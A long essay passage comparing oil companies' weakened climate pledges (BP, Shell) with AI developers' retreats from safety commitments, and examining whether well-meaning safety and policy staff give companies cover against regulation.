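Even a pledge with all five is weak if the company can rewrite it before the date arrives.

### BP's first target

In May 1997 John Browne, BP's chief executive, broke with the rest of the oil industry over climate change. In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) told an audience at Stanford University that BP would control its own emissions, pay for research and aim for $1 billion in solar sales over the next decade. He acknowledged that alternative energy would add to oil and gas, not replace them. In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled other chief executives asking whether he had lost the plot.

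In 1998, The Independent reported that BP would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. This was double the cut that industrialised countries had agreed to at Kyoto, according to EDF, an American environmental group that worked with BP on emissions trading. BP also expected to grow, so by its own account, published by the National Academies, the target meant emissions more than 30 percent below its projection for 2010.

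BP set up an internal market to help meet the target. In such a market, each business unit gets permits for a certain amount of emissions and can sell any it doesn't need to units that emit more. BP tried this with 12 units in 1998 and extended it to the whole company in 2000, according to Environmental Finance. But Victor and House (2006) interviewed managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system* and found that no money changed hands when units traded permits.

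Emissions fell anyway, from 95 million tonnes in 1998 to 81 million in 2001, according to BP's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016). Browne announced in 2002 that the company had met its target eight years early and at no net cost (BP, *Speech by Chief Executive*). If so, BP's managers had mostly stopped wasting gas and energy that were worth saving even without the target.

Staff who worked on the target could fairly call it a success, but it covered only a small part of the harm. In his 1997 speech, Browne said BP's operations emitted about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and put the total at 95 million including the fuel its customers burned. Cutting operational emissions by a tenth saves 0.9 million tonnes, or about 1 percent of the total. In 2002 BP promised to hold its own net emissions flat while increasing oil and gas output by 5.5 percent a year. On the 1997 figures, one year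 of that growth would add about 4.7 million tonnes from customers, five times the saving, though rivals would have sold some of that fuel if BP hadn't.

In 2000 BP had also adopted a sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", which set no date or number that BP could be held to. In 2005 Browne made a more definite promise, to invest $8 billion in alternative energy over ten years, and by BP's account it spent the money ahead of schedule. BP retired its flat emissions target in 2008. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, which killed 11 workers and cost the company more than $65 billion, BP closed its solar business and tried to sell its American wind farms, both part of the alternative energy investment. Its emissions were down to 61.8 million tonnes by 2012, but it had sold many oilfields and refineries to pay for the disaster, and their emissions now counted as the buyers'.

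### The promise to produce less

In 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised something that Browne had ruled out. BP would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent between 2019 and 2030, and raise its low-carbon investment tenfold to about $5 billion a year. This pledge covered the product itself. It had a date and a number, and investors could follow progress in BP's published output. BP also tied part of its staff bonuses to emissions from its operations. But the board faced no penalty if it changed the plan, and it changed the plan twice:

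| Plan announced | Production in 2030, compared with 2019 | Approximate barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 40 percent lower | 1.6 million |
| February 2023 | 25 percent lower | 2.0 million |
| February 2025 | 4 to 12 percent lower | 2.3 to 2.5 million |

Looney made the first change himself, the day BP announced a $27.7 billion profit for 2022. He lost his job later in 2023 over personal conduct, and his finance chief, Murray Auchincloss, replaced him (Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*). In February 2025 Auchincloss cut planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and raised oil and gas spending to $10 billion, RTÉ reported. Total spending would be $13 billion to $15 billion a year, according to DieselNet's *BP resets commercial strategy to focus on oil and gas* (2025).

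BP then replaced Auchincloss too, naming Meg O'Neill, who ran the Australian gas producer Woodside, as chief executive from April 2026. It has not restored its promise to cut production by 40 percent.

### Staff objections at Shell

Shell's low-carbon staff objected more openly than BP's. In late 2020 several of its clean-energy executives left, including Marc van Gerven, who ran its solar, storage and onshore wind businesses. The Financial Times reported that some were frustrated by how slowly the company was moving away from oil. In February 2021, Shell promised to reduce its carbon intensity, the emissions for each unit of energy it sells, by 20 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2016. A company can meet a 20 percent intensity target without reducing its total emissions if it sells 25 percent more energy.

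Caroline Dennett ran a small agency that had surveyed safety culture at Shell's sites for 11 years. In May 2022 she ended the contract with an email to about 1,400 Shell executives and staff and a video on LinkedIn. She accused the company of planning to extract more oil and gas while talking about net zero, and asked managers whether they really believed those plans did no harm. Dennett, a contractor, gave up an important client, and Shell lost a supplier. Shell replied that it was determined to reach net zero by 2050, but it did not change its plans.

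Wael Sawan became Shell's chief executive in January 2023. That June he raised the dividend by 15 percent and dropped a plan to reduce oil output by 1 to 2 percent a year, saying Shell had already achieved the cut by selling oilfields. In September two employees in the low-carbon business published an open letter to him on Shell's internal website. They wrote that the new direction deeply concerned them and that leading the energy transition was the reason they worked there. Within weeks Shell announced it would cut about 200 low-carbon jobs. In March 2024 it loosened the 2030 intensity target to a cut of 15 to 20 percent and dropped the 2035 target, citing uncertainty about the pace of the transition.

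None of these objections visibly changed a target. The stronger pledges of February 2021 followed the executives' departures, but Shell had already been preparing a new strategy and was facing demands from investors and a lawsuit in the Netherlands. After the letter, Shell moved further in the direction its writers opposed. The objectors may have helped to preserve the remaining commitments, since Shell kept its 2050 goal and a promise to halve emissions from its operations by 2030, but large shareholders also supported both.

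The people who wrote the letter had little bargaining power. The threat of exit, as Hirschman described it, works only if managers want the employee to stay, and Shell was about to pay low-carbon staff to leave. The engineers who kept its most profitable gas projects running would have been harder to ignore, but they had less reason to object. AI policy staff may want to consider which of these groups they resemble.

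### Why the oil companies went back

BP attributed its reversal to investor returns. If that explanation is right, companies would retreat from their pledges when their shares do badly, and would pay shareholders more when they retreat. BP fits this pattern well. TerraDaily reported that the company was under pressure to raise its share price, and Argus Media reported that its 2025 plan promised shareholders 30 to 40 percent of operating cash flow. Shell's larger dividend also fits.

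A related explanation is energy prices. Crude oil averaged about $42 a barrel in 2020 and about $100 in 2022, so a promise to leave oil in the ground became far more expensive to keep. If prices explain the reversals, companies should retreat at about the same time, whatever their leaders believe, and their pledges should return when prices fall. The timing supports the first prediction, since the Norwegian company Equinor halved its planned renewables spending less than three weeks before BP's announcement, according to JPT's *BP transitions back, ramps up oil and gas spending*. The evidence so far is against the second, because oil had fallen well below its 2022 price by early 2025 and BP still retreated further.

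A third possibility is that new chief executives drop promises they didn't make, though a change of leader probably just speeds up a retreat that other pressures have already started. Sawan changed course within six months of taking over, but Looney weakened his own pledge, and Auchincloss had helped to run the company that made it.

Weak law explains why nothing stopped these companies from dropping their pledges. On this view, a company keeps the promises that a court or regulator can enforce and drops others when they become expensive. DuPont kept to its phase-out of CFCs, which a treaty backed. But a legal duty does little to protect a pledge if the company expects to get the duty overturned. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from its products, by 45 percent by 2030. Shell appealed, loosened its own targets while the order still stood, and won the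 appeal in November 2024.

The least charitable explanation, that the companies never meant their pledges, seems to fit BP's 1998 target somewhat but not its 2020 plan. Peter Walters, a former head of BP who rejected mainstream climate science, doubted Browne's motives and pointed to his closeness to Tony Blair, according to DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for*. But insincere companies should spend little on their promises, and in 2022 BP paid roughly $4 billion for an American company that makes gas from landfill waste.

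Investors and prices explain most of what happened, and both companies were free to respond to them because they had no enforceable duty to do otherwise. If so, a reformer learns less than she might hope by judging whether her chief executive is sincere, since Looney may well have believed in his pledge and it lasted only two and a half years.

### OpenAI's computing power and xAI's deadline

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. The promise looked fairly strong because it specified an amount and a period, but it excluded any computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, the promised 20 units would be 1.25 percent of the total after four years. The promise also didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year.

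Nobody outside OpenAI could check the allocation, and the company faced no penalty for withholding it. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. That month, ten months into the four years, OpenAI dissolved the team, which was the group best placed to complain.

xAI missed a simpler promise. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The deadline passed in May, and the company published its framework in August. The date allowed outsiders to notice the failure, but it cost xAI little beyond some critical articles.

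### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised more than OpenAI or xAI had. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability and required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise had no set date because it applied only if that happened. The policy also had an important gap, because Anthropic defined the early safeguards in detail but left those for its most capable future models largely blank, intending to fill them in later.

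Anthropic adjusted the policy before it removed the promise. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it made what it called a minor revision, amending a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with published goals that it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action by the whole industry. Governments had become less interested in regulation. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible".

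Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The best of these reasons is that some safeguards were impossible. A company that promises what it can't do will eventually have to break its word or stop work, and Anthropic at least said openly that it was avoiding a stop. But the promise required it to stop in that situation. Careless rivals are a weaker reason for the change, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. It had hoped that its example and better evidence would persuade other companies and governments to follow, and it dropped the promise when too few did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows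 the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some of the explanations for BP's retreat also apply here, but a change of leader does not, because the Anthropic executives who weakened the promise were largely the ones who had made it. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until that year, blames competition. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he writes that people who think their company is the most responsible find it easy to justify compromises that keep it ahead. He still thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere and credits the company with some costly decisions. This is one former employee's account, but what he describes doesn't require anyone to be cynical.

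### Changes up to December 2026

Later versions of the policy restored a little outside oversight. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The same month, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That is much less useful to a safety officer than the old wording, which would have let her tell the chief executive that the policy required a pause, without having to persuade him that it was wise.

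That difference soon had practical effects. On 10 November, Anthropic told American securities regulators that they should treat one of its thresholds, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, as reached (Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo). The company sold shares to the public nine days later. At the end of the month, it delayed its next large training run and announced a trial rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

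Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Evaluators inside Anthropic could in principle check those decisions, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given such evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

| Pledge | Date | Number | Outside check | Result |
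|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, 2020: produce less oil and gas | 2030 | 40 percent | Published output | Abandoned by 2025 |
| Shell, 2021: lower carbon intensity | 2030 and 2035 | 20 and 45 percent | Independent assurance | Weakened in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2023: computing power for safety | Four years | One fifth | None | Team dissolved in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause without safeguards | None | Undefined for later levels | Limited to procedures | Removed in 2026 |
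| Anthropic, 2026: safety roadmap | Yes | For some goals | Mostly none | At least one goal met early |
| Anthropic, 2026: 14-day wait | None | 14 days | Uncertain | On trial |

None of these pledges carried a fine. Shell tied senior managers' pay to carbon intensity, but its board could change the pay formula as easily as the target. The roadmap goal that Anthropic met early was to build an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

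Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate document, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The fine is also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

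The pressure to keep releasing models is much greater. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that it has committed to at least $417 billion in payments for chips and servers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. BP backed away from its production pledge in 2023 even with record profits, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to pause, even when business is good.

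Policy staff who draft the next pledge are unlikely to get a large fine written into it, but they have a better chance of making it slower to change. Anthropic published its February rewrite on the day it took effect, so outsiders could object only afterwards. In 2023, when its leaders expected to keep the promise, Anthropic would have given up little by requiring 90 days' public notice and the trust's consent before weakening any commitment.

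## Whether well-meaning staff give a company cover

A pledge may quieten a company's critics until the company drops it, and the people who write the pledges can have the same effect. Cover is the protection from criticism or regulation that a company gains by employing people known to care about its harms. A senator who has met an AI developer's thoughtful safety researchers may see less need for a law, even if those researchers can't stop a release. A sincere reformer could therefore do more harm by staying than she prevents.

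Cover overlaps with decoupling and greenwashing. Decoupling is a gap between a company's formal policy and its practice or results, and the studies of AI ethics staff found it too. Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record look better than it is. Critics of AI developers call the equivalent "safetywashing". Decoupling is about what a company does, greenwashing is about what it tells people, and cover is about how outsiders respond. Each can occur alone. An oil company that ignores its own rule on burning off gas, and never mentions the rule publicly, has decoupled without greenwashing. If an AI developer describes its safety team accurately and a legislator becomes less wary as a result, the company has cover even though nobody has misled anyone.

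### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations have many departments and procedures that do little for their work because society expects a proper organisation to have them. They argued that adopting these brings trust and money whether or not they help. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner, for example, may attract grants and brighter students, even though it gets less teaching for its money.

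The expected procedures often interfere with daily work, so organisations let the work diverge from them. They leave decisions to professionals, keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value instead of inspecting what people do.

Meyer and Rowan thought staff could give an organisation cover in good faith. They called this good faith "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in the formal policy work hard behind the scenes to make up for its gaps. That work also spares the organisation public embarrassment. An internal reformer who spots a dangerous flaw the night before a release and gets it fixed has prevented some harm, but she may also have prevented the scandal that would have led to a better rule.

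In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it faithfully but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose an AI developer promises two weeks of tests for dangerous abilities before each release. Giving the testers only three days would be policy–practice decoupling, which anyone with access to the calendar could discover. If the testers get the full two weeks but their tests can't detect those abilities, that is means–ends decoupling, and the testers themselves may not know it's happening.

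Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling. Organisations that can't tell whether a policy works keep monitoring and evaluating it. As a result, their internal structures grow more complicated, they constantly reform themselves, and they often divert resources from their main goals. A safety team could spend a year revising its framework and preparing for reviews without anybody learning whether the models had become less dangerous. Sincere employees do much of this work, and outsiders correctly see it as diligent.

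A gap between a company's stated policy and its practice doesn't prove that its leaders wanted one. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure differed in how and why their practice departed from their policy. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged without being planned.

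### Rewards for plans that companies never carried out

Research on executive pay gives unusually clear evidence that outsiders reward appearances. In the 1980s, large American investors complained that chief executives' pay depended too little on performance. Many companies responded by announcing long-term incentive plans, which pay executives for meeting profit targets over three to six years. Some of these companies then made no awards under their plans.

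Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 American companies from 1982 to 1992. They found 197 new plans, 102 of which the companies never carried out. For each plan, they measured the excess return, or how much better the company's shares did than expected around the day it mailed the announcement to shareholders.

| Average excess return | 95 plans carried out | 102 plans never carried out |
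|---|---|---|
| Over two days | 1.85 percent | 2.13 percent |
| Over two days, if the company said the plan served shareholders' interests | 2.15 percent | 2.83 percent |
| Over two days, if it gave no such explanation | 1.44 percent | 1.37 percent |
| Over about 13 months | 1.59 percent | 1.96 percent |

After adjusting for other factors, Westphal and Zajac found no difference in how investors reacted to plans with awards and plans without them. Investors who read the announcements carefully could have told the two apart, because every company that made awards announced them at the same time as the plan.

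The empty plans also seem to have held back other reforms. Investors wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. According to the study's estimates, companies that had adopted an empty plan in the previous three years had about 56 percent lower odds of separating the two jobs than companies that had adopted none. Companies with empty plans added fewer outside directors, too.

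This is close to what the cover argument predicts, but real plans reduced later reforms at least as much as empty ones. A domineering chief executive might also have caused both the empty plan and the lack of reform. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how strong each board had been beforehand, but a few measures of board structure can't fully capture who dominates a company. Unlike a staff member, a pay plan also can't argue in meetings, so it has no benefits to set against the reassurance it provides.

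The pattern extends beyond pay. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac examined large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some carried out their plans, while others left them largely symbolic.

### Sustainability managers

Corporate sustainability managers resemble AI policy staff more closely, and many are sincere. *Climate change, managerial identity, and narrating the self* (Wright and Nyberg, 2015) quotes one who said in 2010 that his children told their friends, "My daddy saves the planet."

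For *Hippies on the Third Floor* (2012), Wright, Nyberg and David Grant interviewed sustainability managers and consultants working for large Australian companies. The interviewees took on different identities with different people. They might be green change agents with colleagues, rational managers making a business case with executives, and committed activists with sympathetic listeners. The interviews show how people kept doing a job with conflicting demands, but not whether their companies' emissions fell.

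Wright and Nyberg's later study, *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017), followed five large Australian companies from 2005 to 2015. At first, executives presented climate change as a chance for innovation and leadership. Managers then turned this into practical measures such as saving energy and selling greener products. But critics kept pointing out the conflict between making a profit and responding to a problem of this size, and the companies resolved it in favour of profit. They wound some measures down, often under a new chief executive, and absorbed others into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" or "resilience", until they treated climate change as ordinary business.

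The managers' own method contributed to this, because a case based on profit fails once the profit disappears. The study is weaker evidence that their presence protected the companies from regulation. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, and it would be far-fetched to attribute the repeal to the good reputation of sustainability managers.

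Staff hired to make a policy look credible sometimes put it into practice. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting system mainly for appearances. The agency needed staff who could explain the system convincingly, so it hired people who believed in it, and they gradually put it into practice. A reformer who suspects that an AI developer wants her only for her reputation could reasonably hope to do the same. But the agency did not depend on budgeting for its income the way an AI developer depends on releases.

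### Desiree Fixler at DWS

In 2020 DWS, a German asset manager mostly owned by Deutsche Bank, hired Desiree Fixler as its group sustainability officer. It dismissed her in March 2021, just before it published an annual report claiming that it had applied environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to €459 billion of investments, more than half of its total. That summer she publicly accused DWS of overstating its efforts. DWS denied the accusation, and a Frankfurt labour court rejected her claim over the dismissal. DWS counted about €115 billion as ESG assets in its next report, which used a stricter definition.

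German police searched DWS's offices in May 2022, and its chief executive announced his resignation within a day. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined DWS $19 million, finding that it had marketed itself as a leader in ESG investing while failing for about three years to adequately implement its own ESG policy. This is both policy–practice decoupling and greenwashing. DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 it accepted a €25 million fine from prosecutors in Frankfurt.

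While Fixler was its sustainability officer, her good reputation gave DWS cover, though she could object to the annual report but couldn't delay it. That cover ended when she left, but her departure alone did the company little visible damage. Her evidence hurt it far more. DWS shares fell by about 14 percent in a day the following August, on reports that American authorities were investigating.

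### The cover argument

The argument that a reformer should refuse such a job, or leave it, has four premises:

1. A company gains outsiders' trust by employing people known to care about its harms.
2. It would lose some of that trust if they left.
3. The trust weakens outside pressure, such as regulation and criticism.
4. The harm this allows is greater than the harm the staff prevent.

Outsiders may not trust well-meaning staff. Derek Yach had worked at WHO, but WHO still didn't trust his tobacco-funded foundation. Most voters couldn't name an AI safety researcher, but a company doesn't need to impress them. It benefits if its policy staff reassure a few hundred legislators, aides and journalists, who are the people they are most likely to meet.

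A company doesn't necessarily lose trust when a reformer leaves. If one governance researcher among forty resigns, hardly anyone outside will notice. If the company keeps the trust either way, she can't be doing harm by staying. But the same is true of each of the forty, and if they all left, people would certainly notice. The staff as a group can therefore give the company a lot of cover even when no single member gives much. Well-known people are exceptions because their departures make news.

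The claim that trust weakens outside pressure is harder to assess, because reformers can also strengthen that pressure. Staff at AI developers began writing voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, and two years later California made such frameworks compulsory with SB 53. Legislators might have found it harder to require something that no company had tried. But the law leaves companies to write most of the rules themselves, and legislators might have demanded more if the voluntary frameworks hadn't existed. The pay study supports the view that reformers weaken outside pressure, while the California law partly supports the view that they strengthen it, so the effect probably depends on what the staff ask governments to do.

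Even if trust does weaken the pressure, one reply to the fourth premise is that somebody less concerned would take the job if the reformer left. The company would then keep much of its cover and lose the person most likely to object. This reply has force, but people who use it to justify staying tend to overestimate how much it proves. The replacement might be nearly as concerned, in which case the reformer adds little by staying. A less concerned replacement would be less likely to object, but would probably also provide less cover, because she would seem less sincere to a sceptical senator.

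### Weighing influence against cover

Suppose an AI developer is about to make a decision that would cause 100 units of harm. A reformer has a 10 percent chance of changing it, and the person who would replace her has a 4 percent chance. Outside the company, legislators are considering a rule that would prevent 80 units of harm. Let *q* be the extra chance that they drop the rule because the company employs her instead of the replacement. Then:

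Net benefit = (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 − *q* × 80

| *q* | Harm she prevents | Harm her cover allows | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 0.075 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

She does net good if *q* is 5 percent and net harm if it is 10 percent. Nobody could measure her effect on a legislature that precisely, so she can't know whether she should take this job. Her sense of how much she achieves won't help either, because she achieves 6 units in every row.

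The answer is clearer for other jobs. If she had a 30 percent chance of changing the decision and her replacement had a 10 percent chance, she would prevent 20 units of harm, and *q* would have to exceed 25 percent before she did net harm. If the chances were 2 percent and 1 percent, she would prevent only 1 unit, and a *q* of 1.25 percent would cancel that benefit. So the argument is weak against people with real power over releases and strong against those with little power but a high public profile.

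If the replacement would reassure legislators just as well, *q* is zero and the reformer should take the job. If she instead persuades legislators that the rule is needed, *q* is negative and the second term becomes a benefit. The formula leaves out her ordinary work, including any safety work that raises sales.

### Advice about jobs at AI developers

Career advisers who worry about AI disagree over whether people who share their worry should work at the leading developers. Those who favour some of these jobs point out that employees can use the most capable models, see information that outsiders can't, and work beside the people who must follow the policies they write. They recommend jobs in safety research, governance, security and running safety frameworks. They are much warier of jobs in sales, communications or making models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in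 the company's leaders.

Opponents reply that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, and that salaries and friendships gradually change what employees believe. Government institutes and non-profit evaluators offer useful work with fewer of these drawbacks. Even advisers who support taking some of the jobs suggest keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to quit, and warn against joining mainly to change its culture.

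Some of these advisers also doubt the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. An employer's first choice is probably better at the job than its second, so a person who takes harmful work makes some difference. The same reasoning supports the reformer in a useful post, because it suggests that the gap between 10 and 4 percent is real.

People in this debate pay more attention to whether staff speed up AI than to whether they give the company cover. Considering cover would change which jobs look best. A security engineer who protects a model from theft does useful work and gives the company little cover, because few legislators know she exists. A governance researcher with a large following, whose papers have no effect on when the company releases a model, gives it a lot of cover and does little useful work. The officer who oversees safety commitments also gives a lot of cover,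 but may have enough power to justify it.

An applicant could ask what she would be able to stop and how the company would use her name. She could also reduce her own *q*, for example by staying out of recruitment videos, being open about which decisions she doesn't control, and continuing to support outside regulation. If the company objected to all of this, that would suggest it wanted to hire her at least partly for cover.

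### How to tell whether cover is at work

Lobbying records can help show whether a company uses well-meaning staff as cover. If a company tells legislators that a law is unnecessary because its own experts already handle the risk, it is using those experts as cover. If it mentions the same people while asking for binding rules, it isn't, at least on that issue. Researchers could collect a company's letters and testimony over several years and count how often each happens.

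The timing of appointments can also suggest that a company is seeking cover, but it can mislead. On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI on leaving its Superalignment team, the company announced a new safety committee whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. This looked like an attempt to quieten critics, but in September Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay releases. An honest company would also respond to a scandal by appointing people, so the test is how much power those people have a year later, after press coverage has faded.

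The strongest evidence of cover would be an official dropping a planned inspection and giving the company's respected safety team as the reason, or agencies inspecting companies with well-known teams less often than equally risky companies without them. Another test is whether scrutiny increases after such staff leave. In July 2024, two months after the Superalignment team's leaders resigned, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask, among other things, whether it would keep its promise of computing power for safety research. The senators may have felt reassured while the team existed, which would be evidence of cover, or they may have learned of the problem from the people who left. Telling these apart would require knowing what the senators thought before the resignations.

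## Staff who speak for the company to governments

When a senator asks whether an AI developer supports a bill, a government affairs employee has to give the company's answer, even if she disagrees with it. Reformers in other jobs produced work that still existed after the company rejected it. Victor DeNoble's results stayed the same after Philip Morris decided to hide them, and an integrity engineer's safeguard still existed as code after a meeting rejected it. A government affairs employee's work is the company's position itself, so if she argues for supporting a bill and loses, no one outside the company hears her argument, and she may then have to explain to a committee why the bill is a mistake.

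An employee who speaks to governments for the company can shape its position, soften it or present it. She shapes it if she influences what the company asks for before executives have decided. If she can't change their minds, she may still soften it, for example by turning flat opposition into an offer to drop the opposition in return for amendments. She presents it when she explains it to officials and defends it against critics. A reformer who takes the job to shape positions may spend most of her week presenting them.

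### The Tobacco Institute and the climate primer

American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 to speak for them in Washington and the state capitals. For decades its spokespeople said nobody had proved that smoking caused disease. In a May 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, one of its vice presidents, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer thought the strategy had stopped working, and he tried to shift the industry's position toward more denial rather than reform. He wanted the institute to promote other explanations for smokers' illnesses, such as inherited traits.

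Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator who had lobbied for the Tobacco Institute, turned against it only after he had stopped working for it and developed throat cancer. In 1995 he publicly admitted misleading people, and he campaigned for tobacco control until he died the next year. The institute's message was so rigid that someone with his later views could hardly have done the job.

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, gave its technical staff more freedom. In 1995 a committee under Leonard Bernstein, a chemical engineer at Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for the coalition's members. The primer said that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential effect of human emissions on the climate, "is well established and cannot be denied", but that nobody could yet predict accurately how much warming would follow or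 when. Another section reviewed contrarian theories, such as the idea that changes in the sun explained the warming, and found that they offered no convincing argument against the mainstream account.

The coalition's operating committee accepted the primer but had the section on contrarians removed. The New York Times reported this in 2009, after the documents emerged in a lawsuit. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told the newspaper that the coalition's leaders hadn't known of a gap between the public campaign and the advisers' views. His claim is hard to reconcile with the committee's decision to remove the section.

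Bernstein's committee had some success, since a lobby group's own paper conceded the basic science. But the missing section was the one that would have hindered the lobbying, because a legislator who had heard a contrarian theory from one of the coalition's allies could have answered with the coalition's own analysis. The passage on uncertainty, which the industry could use, stayed in. A policy employee who wants to know how much influence she has should therefore look at which of her sentences the company deleted, and whether they would have hurt its interests.

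### Facebook's policy office

Facebook's public policy office, which dealt with governments and vetted the integrity teams' safeguards, also oversaw the rules on what people could post. Monika Bickert, who ran the content rules, reported for years to the office's head, Joel Kaplan. This arrangement can help a reformer, because staff who know a country well can warn that a rule will silence its journalists, and they have a say in the product that an ordinary lobbyist lacks. But officials can also exploit it. A minister who wants a post taken down can hint that his help with a tax or a licence depends on it.

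Katie Harbath, a former Republican digital strategist, worked at Facebook for ten years and led its policy work on elections. After she left in 2021, she told the Wall Street Journal that she still thought social media had done more good than harm in politics, but only by about 52 to 48, and that the balance was getting worse. Her judgement carries some weight because it is mild, and because she had helped campaigns use the platform and so had reason to think well of it.

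Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, talked Facebook into hiring her in 2011 because she expected the company to need diplomats. It dismissed her in 2017. In her memoir *Careless People* (2025), she alleges that executives were so keen to enter China that the company developed censorship tools to satisfy the Chinese government. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations about its executives, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It also said that its past interest in China was no secret and that it had not gone ahead with the plans.

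Wynn-Williams and Meta each have reasons to describe the past in ways that favour themselves, but even by her own account she seldom changed an important decision. She spent much of her time presenting the company at a very senior level, by arranging meetings between its executives and heads of government.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published the position that its government affairs staff would take to Congress. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) said Congress shouldn't pre-empt state law, meaning remove the states' power to regulate the same matter, unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the pre-emption should be narrow. The framework was less definite about stopping dangerous models, offering options that ranged from letting an agency prohibit further releases after certain violations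 to making the agency sue first.

Then on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico relied on three unnamed sources, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June proposals. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that never mentions Anthropic. Every page was marked "Attorney Work Product". The findings section was empty, and many penalties and time limits were still blank or in brackets.

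Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model's development, release or internal use only with an order from a federal court in Washington. To get one, it would have to show an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, a loss of control, or automated research that made one of these worse, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Commerce would need to show why no milder measure would be enough. The order would last 45 days, after which Commerce would have to prove the whole case again.

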